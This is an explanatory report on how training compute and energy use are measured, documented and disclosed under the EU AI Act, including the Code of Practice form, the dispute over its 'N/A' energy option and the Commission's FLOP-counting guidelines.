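# Training compute and energy figures in EU AI Act documentation and in voluntary model disclosures

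## What training compute and energy figures measure, and who reports them

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and training energy is the electricity used in that training. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires many developers of large general-purpose models to record both. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into their own products. Some developers also publish the figures voluntarily, but the leading ones now mostly omit them.

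Training compute and energy use are less closely related than one might expect. People often use one as a proxy for the other because both grow with the size of the training run.

### Counting operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and an architecture, which determines how those numbers combine with an input to produce an output. Before training, the parameters are more or less random, and so is the output. Training means running data through the model and adjusting the parameters slightly each time. The data is text split into tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word.

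Each round of training has two steps. In the forward pass, the computer runs a batch of tokens through the model to predict, usually, the next token. The loss is the gap between the prediction and the real token. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the same calculations to find how much each parameter contributed to the loss and in which direction to adjust it. The computer repeats both steps for each batch, through trillions of tokens.

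Nearly all the computation in training is multiplication and addition of floating-point numbers, and each such step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The architecture determines how many operations each token needs, so a developer can calculate the total before training begins. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's science service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that the forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token and the backward pass about twice that. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens therefore doubles the FLOP count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of an unnamed model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

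That calculation assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them, so Erben and colleagues count only the parameters active for each token. If a model activates a tenth of its parameters for each token, a calculation based on the total parameter count gives a figure ten times too high.

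FLOP is a total count of operations and is easily mistaken for FLOP per second, which is a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in a paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of Nvidia's A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. At the same rate, about a thousand A100s would need a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, the level above which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

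In practice the training run would need more than a thousand chips, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, and Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. At 40% utilisation, the run would need 2,500 chips.

Developers who disclose anything about their hardware often report GPU-hours. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI training, and a GPU-hour is one such chip in use for one hour. The amount of computation done in a GPU-hour depends on the chip. The European Commission's guidelines describe two unnamed models, assuming 50% utilisation for both. An image generator took 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, or about 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP). A language model took 370,000 GPU-hours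 on the newer H100s, or 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about six times the computation in less than twice the hours.

### From operations to electricity

Power is the rate at which a machine draws electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total it draws over a period, measured in watt-hours. A data centre that draws a steady 10 megawatts uses 10 megawatt-hours every hour. A European home typically uses three or four megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If each H100 in the example above drew 700 watts throughout, the chips alone would have used about 260 megawatt-hours, or a year's electricity for some seventy homes. The model in that example was small, with one billion parameters. Erben and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took nearly sixty times as many operations to train.

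Sixty times the compute does not necessarily mean sixty times the electricity, because the energy used per FLOP varies. Newer chips tend to do more operations per watt-hour. The number format matters too. A computer can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and Erben and colleagues note that each halving typically lets the same chip do twice as many operations per second. The European Commission asks providers to count all operations equally whatever the format, so two runs can have identical compute figures even if one kept the chips busy for half as long. An extreme case is BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler steps. Erben and colleagues cite energy savings of 8.8 to 38.8 times over conventional operations.

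Utilisation also affects the energy figure, since a chip that is waiting for data still draws power. The data centre adds to the figure too, because it uses electricity for cooling and loses some in its power supply. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. For the same FLOP count, 260 megawatt-hours at the equipment become 312 at the site's meter with a PUE of 1.2, and 390 with a PUE of 1.5.

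A provider can still estimate energy use from compute by making assumptions about these factors, and the AI Act allows this where the actual consumption is unknown. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says the standards meant to set the detailed requirements are not yet available. For now, the usefulness of an estimate depends largely on which assumptions the provider chooses and whether it documents them.

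### Training and inference

Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. It needs only the forward pass, so it uses about a third as much compute per token as training does. But inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model, and for a popular model the total can become very large. Training figures leave all of this out, and the gap is probably widening. According to *AI scaling*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, capacity for agentic inference (models working through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity in general.

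Training and inference overlap more than their definitions suggest. Developers first pre-train a model on huge amounts of text. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the good ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes reinforcement learning as the stage in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Producing those attempts is technically inference, but it happens during training.

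How much post-training adds to a compute figure depends on the model. Erben and colleagues estimate that one form of post-training, fine-tuning on examples, added only about 1% to the pre-training compute of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, they put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget. A year earlier, Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only pre-training, partly because the other stages used so little compute. That reason is now weaker, and the AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative training compute, which includes later work meant to raise the model's capabilities before release. Readers therefore need to know which stages a training compute figure covers in order to interpret it.

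### Why people want the figures

Interest in compute comes from scaling laws, the finding that a model's loss falls in a fairly regular way as pre-training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that it tracks cost, which keeps the regulatory burden on firms that can afford it. The European Commission adds that compute combines model size and quantity of data in a single number, so one threshold can replace two. The Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model uses 10^23 FLOP together with the ability to generate language, images or video. The Act sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP.

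The Commission also calls compute an "imperfect proxy", and the imperfections are substantial. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute required falls around sixfold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP to reach one year takes about 1.7 × 10^24 the next, so a model with that ability can fall well below the systemic-risk threshold. A small amount of post-training can also make a single model much more capable. Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as the original training. Other gains don't appear in the training figure at all. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the inference stage, notes that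 developers get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try many times. It concludes that training compute does not determine capability for the most advanced models.

The paper still accepts training compute as a first screen, although this argument, taken at face value, would rule out the threshold. Its position is close to what Heim and Koessler originally recommended, which was to use compute to pick out models for closer examination and then test the models themselves to decide what precautions to take. That limited use seems right, because training compute can distinguish a model that took 10^22 FLOP from one that took 10^25 but is a poor guide to which of two models from different years is more capable.

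Climate policymakers use energy figures to estimate emissions, which depend on the megawatt-hours used and how the local grid generates them. Grid planners care more about how many megawatts of power a site will draw, where, and from when. The Bundesnetzagentur cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres accounted for up to 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2024 and that their demand will double by 2030. The energy used to train one model is a small part of that demand. Calculating emissions from a training energy figure also requires the data centre's location, and calculating average power requires the duration of the run.

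### Who holds the figures

The first channel is confidential. Under the Act, a provider is a firm that develops a general-purpose model, or has another firm develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, wherever the firm is based. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation that covers computational resources and energy consumption, and must give it to the AI Office on request, but they do not have to publish it. Providers of free and open-source models may be exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

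The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has more than 125 staff, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page. Under the Act, the Commission can evaluate models, request information and impose sanctions. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. National authorities, which supervise much of the rest of the Act, can ask the AI Office to obtain information on their behalf.

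Downstream providers, the firms that build their own AI systems on someone else's model, receive a separate set of documents without having to ask. The European Commission's list of required contents covers intended tasks, technical specifications, integration and training data, but not compute or energy. Most of these firms have little need for those figures. However, their absence could make it hard for a firm that retrains a model heavily to tell whether it has become a provider itself, which happens once its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

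The second channel is voluntary disclosure. When developers release a model, they usually publish a model card, system card or technical report that describes the model, its test results and its risks, and they largely decide whether to include compute or energy figures. Erben and colleagues found in 2025 that, among the makers of reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about training methods or how it divided its compute. Some information is now published outside these documents. For instance, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers company-wide allocation of computing capacity, which is different from the compute used for any one model.

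Regulators have also relied on voluntary disclosures. The GPU-hours for both unnamed models above came from public model cards, and the European Commission used those models, among others, to justify its 10^23 threshold. As model cards disclose less, the AI Office can still ask providers for figures directly, but researchers, customers and grid planners cannot. How much this matters depends on what each channel contains, whether figures from the two can be safely compared, and what regulators gain from numbers the public never sees.

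## What the AI Act requires a provider to record, and the dispute over missing energy figures

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act is the basis for the confidential channel and also requires providers to keep the technical documentation up to date. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents but does not require particular units, precision or methods for compute or energy. The Code of Practice, which providers can sign to show that they comply, includes a form that specifies some of these details. A member of the European Parliament complained that the Code undercuts the Act because the form allows providers to enter "N/A" for training energy.

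### What the annex lists

Annex XI has one section for all general-purpose models and another for models with systemic risk. The extra section covers evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture. Everything on compute and energy is in the section for all models, so providers of very large models have to record the same quantities as providers of small ones.

Those quantities are the number of parameters, the computational resources used in training, the training time, and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". The annex gives the number of floating-point operations only as an example of computational resources, so on its wording alone a count of GPU-hours might be enough. The energy item isn't limited to training, and its natural meaning includes the electricity a model uses when people run it.

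The documentation must contain at least these items "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The qualifier probably governs the amount of detail, so a start-up with a one-billion-parameter model might describe its training in a paragraph where a frontier developer would need several pages. It could also be read as letting the provider of a small, low-risk model leave out whole items, but that reading makes little sense for compute. The AI Office uses compute to judge a model's size, so a provider can hardly cite small size as a reason for not recording compute.

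Firms that modify another firm's model have a lighter duty. If the modification is large enough to make the firm a provider, its commitments under the Code cover only the modification, according to Oliver and Bommasani's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The compute and energy figures for such a model may therefore cover some fine-tuning but omit the other firm's original training. The form has a field for the original model's name, which is the first place to check when a figure is surprisingly low.

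### The exemption for open models

The exemption for free and open-source models in Article 53(2) applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the parameters along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. The exemption doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B, for example, but Meta used nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train it, well above the threshold.

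Anyone can count a model's parameters once they are public, but a provider can meet every condition of the open-source exemption without revealing the model's training compute or energy use. Some developers that publish these figures voluntarily may therefore have no duty to record them. DeepSeek, one of the more forthcoming developers, may be exempt for R1 because it released the model under a permissive open-source licence and outside estimates put its compute below 10^25 FLOP. A closed developer must have both figures on file even if it publishes nothing.

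A provider that relies on the exemption still needs to know roughly how much compute it used, because the exemption ends at the systemic-risk threshold. It has no similar reason to work out its energy use.

### When the duty applies

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025 to models that reach the EU market on or after that date. Providers of earlier models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is one of these earlier models. Developers of models that old may never have metered the electricity, and may only be able to estimate it from compute.

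Enforcement started later than the documentation duty. PYMNTS's *EU Publishes Final AI Code of Practice to Guide Compliance* gives 2026 as the first year of enforcement for new models and 2027 for existing ones. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so for almost a year a provider that launched a model in September 2025 had to have the documentation but the Commission could not fine it.

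The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in June 2026. It took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). High-risk systems are applications in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and their rules are separate from those for general-purpose models. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time.

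Those postponements don't affect the dates for model documentation. The Commission sent its first requests to model providers four weeks after the Omnibus took effect, which also suggests that the documentation duty was unchanged. A provider should still check the consolidated text of Article 53 and Annex XI, because the Omnibus could have changed details other than the dates.

### The form, field by field

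*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the Code as a tool to make compliance easier while outside bodies develop technical standards. Oliver and Bommasani led the working group on the Code's Transparency Chapter, which has the *Model Documentation Form* as an appendix. A signatory can choose another layout but must document everything the Form covers. Tick boxes beside each field show who may see the entry.

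| Field | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Total, to two significant figures | One of eight size bands | One of eight size bands |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training time | Calendar days and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | FLOP, to the order of magnitude | Nothing |
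| Training energy | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures, or "N/A" | Same as the AI Office | Nothing |
| Inference | FLOP for a benchmark task, to two significant figures | Same as the AI Office | Nothing |

Providers can give more digits than the minimum precision requires. They also describe their methods for compute, energy and inference, and the AI Office and national authorities may see these descriptions. The descriptions are necessary because the Commission has not used its power to set a common method.

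The AI Office receives a model's parameter count as a number, such as 7.3 × 10^10. National authorities and downstream providers receive a range, which for that model would be 50 to 100 billion. Annex XI and Annex XII, the Act's list of information for downstream providers, both include the number of parameters and don't mention ranges, so the Form gives these recipients less detail than the Act's wording suggests.

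The Form has a field for total parameters but none for active parameters, which determine the compute of a mixture-of-experts model. A provider can mention the active parameters in the general description of the model's design, which has a recommended length of 100 words.

For a dense model, the AI Office can check the provider's compute figure by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six, the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. A national authority can do this only very roughly. For the Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, it would see a band of 500 million to 5 billion parameters and a data figure of 3 × 10^12. Those entries are consistent with anything from 9 × 10^21 to 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

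**Training time.** The provider states which period it is measuring and its length. National authorities see the length as a range: under one month, one to three months, three to six, or more than six. The AI Office sees the number of calendar days and, for each type of chip, the number of "hardware days", where one hardware day is one chip in use for one day. The *Model Documentation Form* gives as examples 90 calendar days, 400,000 hardware days on Nvidia A100s and 200,000 on H100s. A training run with those figures would have used about 6,700 chips at a time on average.

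Chip-days are probably the most useful entry on the Form for checking the others, since they relate to both compute and energy. Unfortunately, the Form requires only one significant figure, so an entry of 1 × 10^5 chip-days could mean anything from 95,000 to almost 150,000.

Signatories must report training compute in FLOP, so GPU-hours alone are not enough, even if the annex might allow them. The AI Office receives an entry such as 2.4 × 10^25, while national authorities receive only the power of ten, which is too coarse to show whether a model exceeds the systemic-risk threshold. If the provider rounds down, an entry of 10^25 could mean anything from 1 × 10^25 to almost 10 × 10^25. If it rounds to the nearest power of ten, the same entry could also mean 5 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. The Form doesn't specify which kind of rounding to use.

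A provider can measure or estimate the energy used in training. National authorities see this figure at the same precision as the AI Office, although they see compute only to the nearest power of ten. The Form doesn't specify whether the energy figure should cover only the chips or the whole data centre, so the provider has to make this clear in the method note. A provider may enter "N/A" if it cannot estimate the energy because a compute or hardware supplier hasn't given it critical information. It should then state what kind of information is missing.

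The Form departs from the annex less noticeably on inference. The heading above the field refers to energy consumption, but the provider chooses a task, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and reports the number of operations (FLOP) needed to complete it. A footnote explains that the energy used in inference depends on more than the model itself, so the Form covers only the part that depends on the model. The Green Software Foundation, a body that promotes lower-emission software, lists energy consumption during inference among the Form's requirements, but the Form has no field for it in megawatt-hours.

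The footnote's reasoning is fair, since chips and data centres differ, but the result is of little use to a regulator. Counting only the forward pass, a dense model with 7.3 × 10^10 parameters needs about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP for 100,000 tokens. The AI Office could work that out from the parameter count, but not how many tokens the model generates in a year, and the Form has no field for that either.

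### Keeping and sharing the record

Signatories update the documentation when relevant information changes and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model reached the market. If a provider trains a released model further and revises its compute figure, it keeps both the old and new figures on file. Signatories also commit to checking the information for quality and protecting it from unintended changes. Neither Oliver and Bommasani's text nor the Act requires an outside audit of the entries.

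Every signatory publishes contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. A request from the AI Office must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only items strictly necessary for the task. Officials who receive the answers must keep them confidential. Downstream providers can ask for more than the Form gives them if they need it to understand the model or meet their own duties, and the signatory normally has 14 days to reply. A firm could make such a request to find out whether its retraining has used more than a third of the original compute, though the signatory can invoke trade secrecy.

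The Code also encourages signatories to consider whether they can publish some or all of the documentation, but a signatory that considers this and publishes nothing has still followed the recommendation.

### Signatories and everyone else

OpenAI and Google were still reviewing the Code when the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, PYMNTS reported. Both later signed. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, also included Amazon, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so the Form doesn't bind it.

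The Act applies to all of them regardless. Under Article 53(4), a provider that doesn't follow an approved code or a harmonised standard has to show that it has other adequate means of complying. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that such a provider compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. A non-signatory can use the Form as a template, but it has made no commitment under the Code that it could cite to defend an "N/A", so it has to justify the missing figure under the Act itself.

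### The complaint about "N/A"

Energy was hard to measure well before the Code. Late in 2024, Euronews (2024) reported that Irina Orssich, the Commission's head of sector for AI policy, said energy had come up in the negotiations over the Act, but "it was hardly possible to measure it", and the negotiators had found no measurable way to put it into law. The Commission was still looking for benchmarks.

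On 29 July 2025, less than three weeks after the Code came out, Sergey Lagodinsky wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for digital policy. Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, had followed the Act throughout its passage. According to Bertuzzi's *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (2025), he argued that the "N/A" option was a last-minute addition and contradicted the legal text. He urged the Commission to fix the problem when it assessed whether the Code was adequate. Three days later, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found the Code adequate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

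The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate, not amend individual parts. He then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. He argued that the exemption made the transparency duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*, 30 October 2025). He had also proposed that the Commission approve the Code through an implementing act, a legal measure that would give it general validity across the EU. That proposal depends on the Commission fixing the Code first, since approving the existing text would have strengthened the option he objected to.

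The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* (2026) lists as case 3162/2025/MIK. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to respond to the specific concerns about energy reporting, to clarify why it believed it could not assess individual elements of the Code, and to explain how it would decide whether to adopt an implementing act. She also requested a first meeting by 20 March.

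While the inquiry was open, the Commission was working on how to measure AI's energy use. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) describes a consultation of AI developers, open until 15 May, for a study on the Act's energy objectives and a possible energy label for AI. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports the Commission's view that a full picture requires data on both electricity consumption and computational resources. By that standard, even a properly completed inference field in the Form provides incomplete information.

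Anjinho closed the case on 8 October 2026. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) uses the word "encouraged" for her message to the Commission, which she has no power to order to act. She also cannot rewrite the Code or give a binding interpretation of the Act, which is a matter for the Court of Justice of the European Union, so the closure by itself changed neither text.

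### Can a provider lawfully leave the figure out?

The wording of *Annex XI* favours Lagodinsky. The documentation "shall contain at least" the listed items, which include a known or estimated energy figure. If consumption is unknown, the annex provides for an estimate based on computational resources. The provider should always have a basis for this estimate, because the preceding item requires it to record those resources. The Form itself has no "N/A" option for training compute.

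The Form's own examples can be converted into an energy estimate using only the chips' rated power. The 400,000 A100-days, at about 400 watts per chip, come to 3,840 megawatt-hours, and the 200,000 H100-days, at 700 watts, come to 3,360, for a total of roughly 7,200 megawatt-hours for the chips alone. Cooling would add to that, and chips often draw less than their rated power, but the estimate is good enough to tell a large training run from a small one.

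Some providers know less. For example, a firm might retrain a model through a cloud service that charges by the token and doesn't reveal which chips it uses. If the firm can work out that the job took 10^24 FLOP, it can still set rough limits on the energy used. H100s at 60% utilisation would use about 330 megawatt-hours, and A100s at 20% would use about 1,800. The estimate is poor, because the upper figure is more than five times the lower, but it's more informative than "N/A".

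I don't think the Form's "N/A" option can be defended by treating the energy estimate as optional. The figure "may" be based on computational resources, but "may" most naturally refers to the choice of method, and "shall contain" still determines whether a figure has to appear. The qualifier about size and risk is also a weak defence, because whether a cloud company shares its electricity data has nothing to do with how large or dangerous the model is, and the Form allows "N/A" even for the largest models.

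A better defence of the "N/A" option is that it is narrower than its critics suggest. The Green Software Foundation, which also calls it a loophole, describes it as available to providers that lack critical information from a supplier. But the Form also requires that the missing information leave the provider unable to estimate the energy, and its method field repeats that providers may estimate from compute. Together, these passages reserve "N/A" for a provider that has considered a compute-based estimate and found it impossible, and it would be unreasonable for the law to require a number that nobody can produce.

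On that narrow reading, the Code and the Act hardly conflict, but the option has almost no legitimate use. Providers may read it more broadly, because the Form doesn't define "critical information". A firm that doesn't want to give an energy figure could decide that the missing meter readings are critical. It would be taking a legal risk, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as Oliver and Bommasani recognise.

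The Commission's argument that it can judge the Code only as a whole is persuasive about amendments but less so about assessment. It would be odd for the Commission to rewrite single lines of a Code that independent experts drafted with contributions from industry, civil society and academia. However, under Article 56(6) of the Act, a code's adequacy depends on whether it covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, and it's hard to see how anyone could determine that without checking each obligation. The Commission could also have left the Code unchanged and stated in its own guidelines that "N/A" is acceptable only when a compute-based estimate is impossible.

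A missing energy figure is a minor obstacle for the AI Office, because officials can do the multiplication above using the chip-days in the training-time field. National authorities see only the order of magnitude of the compute, not the chip-days, so their own estimate could be off by a factor of ten before they make any assumption about the hardware. Allowing providers to write "N/A" also weakens their incentive to collect better data. A provider that must produce a number has more reason to demand electricity data from its cloud supplier when it signs the contract.

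A provider that rents its chips would be safer entering an energy estimate. Its method note would give the chip type, assumed power and overhead, and list what the supplier withheld.

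## Calculating training compute under the Commission's guidelines

The Form leaves the method for calculating training compute to the provider. The closest thing to an official method is the annex to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which covers what to count, two ways of counting it and how much error the Commission allows. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that departs from the annex will probably have to explain why.

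The July 2025 text still appears to be current. The Swedish version of the European Commission's download page, *Riktlinjer om omfattningen av skyldigheterna för leverantörer av AI-modeller för allmänna ändamål* (2025), offered no other text in late August 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but the criteria it describes match the 2025 text, so the dates are probably wrong.

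### Two meanings of training compute

The European Commission uses "training compute" for two quantities. For a model without systemic risk, the term means the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. In the test for whether a model poses systemic risk, it means cumulative training compute, which is broader.

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to update a model's parameters and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The model's training compute is 9 × 10^24 FLOP under the narrow definition but 1.1 × 10^25 under the broad one, which is over the systemic-risk threshold. A provider near the threshold has to calculate the broad figure first, because the narrow definition applies only if the model turns out not to pose systemic risk.

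It's less clear which definition belongs in the Form. The Commission wrote the annex to help providers apply the Act's thresholds. Its definitions cover only "these guidelines", and nothing in the annex extends them to the Form's compute field. Two providers could therefore use different definitions, and each could defend its choice. It's safer to enter the cumulative figure and name the definition in the method note. A provider that generated a lot of private data should also give the narrow figure there.

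### What to include

Under the European Commission's guidelines, cumulative training compute generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Pre-training and fine-tuning always count, because they change the parameters directly.

Training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model) if that data isn't publicly accessible. The provider counts the forward passes for every sample generated, including those it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the forward passes for all 100.

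Generating synthetic data can take far more compute than the training itself. For example, a developer might use a dense model with 405 billion parameters to generate ten trillion tokens, keep one trillion of them, and train a model with eight billion parameters on those. At two operations per parameter for each token, generating the data takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the small model takes about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. A developer that counted only the training would report less than 1% of the cumulative total.

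The calculation is harder if the developer generated the data with another company's model over the internet, because the developer can't see the hardware and often doesn't know the model's size. Erben and colleagues cite this as a practical limit on what a definition of cumulative compute can cover. The annex makes no exception for this case, so the developer has to estimate the compute and record its assumptions.

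When a developer merges several trained models into one, or starts a new model from the parameters of an old one, the compute used to produce the earlier parameters also counts. If a developer combined ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, the total under the annex would be 10^26. When models are combined into a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest one. They argue that the combination draws on existing abilities and doesn't necessarily create new ones, but concede that their rule would let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

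When a provider averages snapshots from a single training run, it counts their shared compute only once, because each snapshot builds on the one before.

### What to leave out

The European Commission gives examples of compute that providers need not count, and the effect on the figure varies a good deal between them.

| Compute a provider may leave out | Effect on the figure |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Removes the whole cost of generation, even if the provider made the data itself |
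| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | Usually a small reduction, since tests need only forward passes |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | Limits the figure to one model; the whole project may have used several times as much |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's outputs | Hides the larger training run from which a small model got some of its abilities |
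| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning | Understates the cost of reinforcement learning, especially if the reward model is large |
| Recomputing activations, the intermediate results that a chip discards to save memory | Avoids an increase of up to about a third |

The backward pass needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so a chip that has discarded them to save memory has to run the forward pass again. This recomputation, the last item, raises the count from six operations per parameter for each token to eight without making the model more capable. Leaving it out gives the same figure for the same training whether or not the developer was short of memory.

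The exclusion for public synthetic data is odder. The Commission's reason is that such data may be indistinguishable from other data on the internet. That makes sense for a developer that collects someone else's synthetic text, but less sense for one that generated the text and knows exactly how much compute that took. In the example above, publishing the generated data would cut the small model's figure from 8.1 × 10^24 to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP without changing the model.

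For distillation, the exclusion covers training the parent model but not running it, so the parent's forward passes still count when they generate private training data. The annex is less clear about whether running a reward model counts, since it excludes only the training of auxiliary models. The general rule suggests that it does, because the scores contribute to what the model being trained learns.

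Tuning sometimes adds very little to a model's total training compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of Tülu 405B, an openly documented model that its developers tuned using comparisons between better and worse answers. The tuning step, including the passes through a fixed reference copy of the model, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, while the original training took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues would leave most synthetic data out of the compute count, because a developer can reuse it for other models and an auditor can't easily tell which model generated it. They acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with the Act, since one of its recitals lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. The Commission followed the recital and included synthetic data generation.

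### The hardware-based formula

The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

In the formula C = N × L × H × U, C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average utilisation. A provider that has a total in GPU-hours can multiply it by 3,600 and use the result in place of N × L.

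Training the annex's Model H, the small language model from the first section, took 370,000 GPU-hours, or 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed 1.32 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. At 50% utilisation, the European Commission puts the total at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Model H used far more than 10^23 FLOP, so the assumed 50% utilisation does not affect its status. The assumption does matter for Model B, the image generator, whose 200,000 hours on A100s come to 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP at 50% utilisation but only 8.6 × 10^22 at 40%, which is below the threshold in the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model.

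Peak speed comes straight from a data sheet, but it is easy to pick the wrong number. Nvidia advertises a peak 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, but this applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros in a set pattern. The peak for ordinary calculations is 989 trillion. Peak speed also depends on the number format, even though the Commission counts operations in every format equally. Utilization (U) has to be measured against the same peak speed used for H, or the result can be wrong by a factor of two.

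If the number of chips changes during training, the provider applies the formula to each period separately and adds the results. If it uses different types of chip at the same time, H is their average speed, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

### The architecture-based formula

The other approach starts from the model and its data. In general, the provider multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For large dense language models this simplifies to:

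C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers often write the formula as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, not the number of chips. For the annex's Model A, the first section's example of a dense model, the calculation is 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

D counts every token each time the model trains on it. The annex's Model G had 61 billion tokens of data, but its developer trained the model on them 164 times, so D is about ten trillion. A provider that used the dataset's size as D would underestimate training compute by a factor of 164.

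The figure of six operations per parameter per token applies when training updates every parameter. Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train the rest, for example when they add image capabilities to a text model. Erben and colleagues count four operations per token for each frozen parameter.

The formula also ignores most of the computation used for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. This computation increases with the length of the text. In a footnote, the European Commission treats it as negligible when the number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input. Almost any model would meet this condition as written, since one twelfth of a 131,000-token input is only about 11,000.

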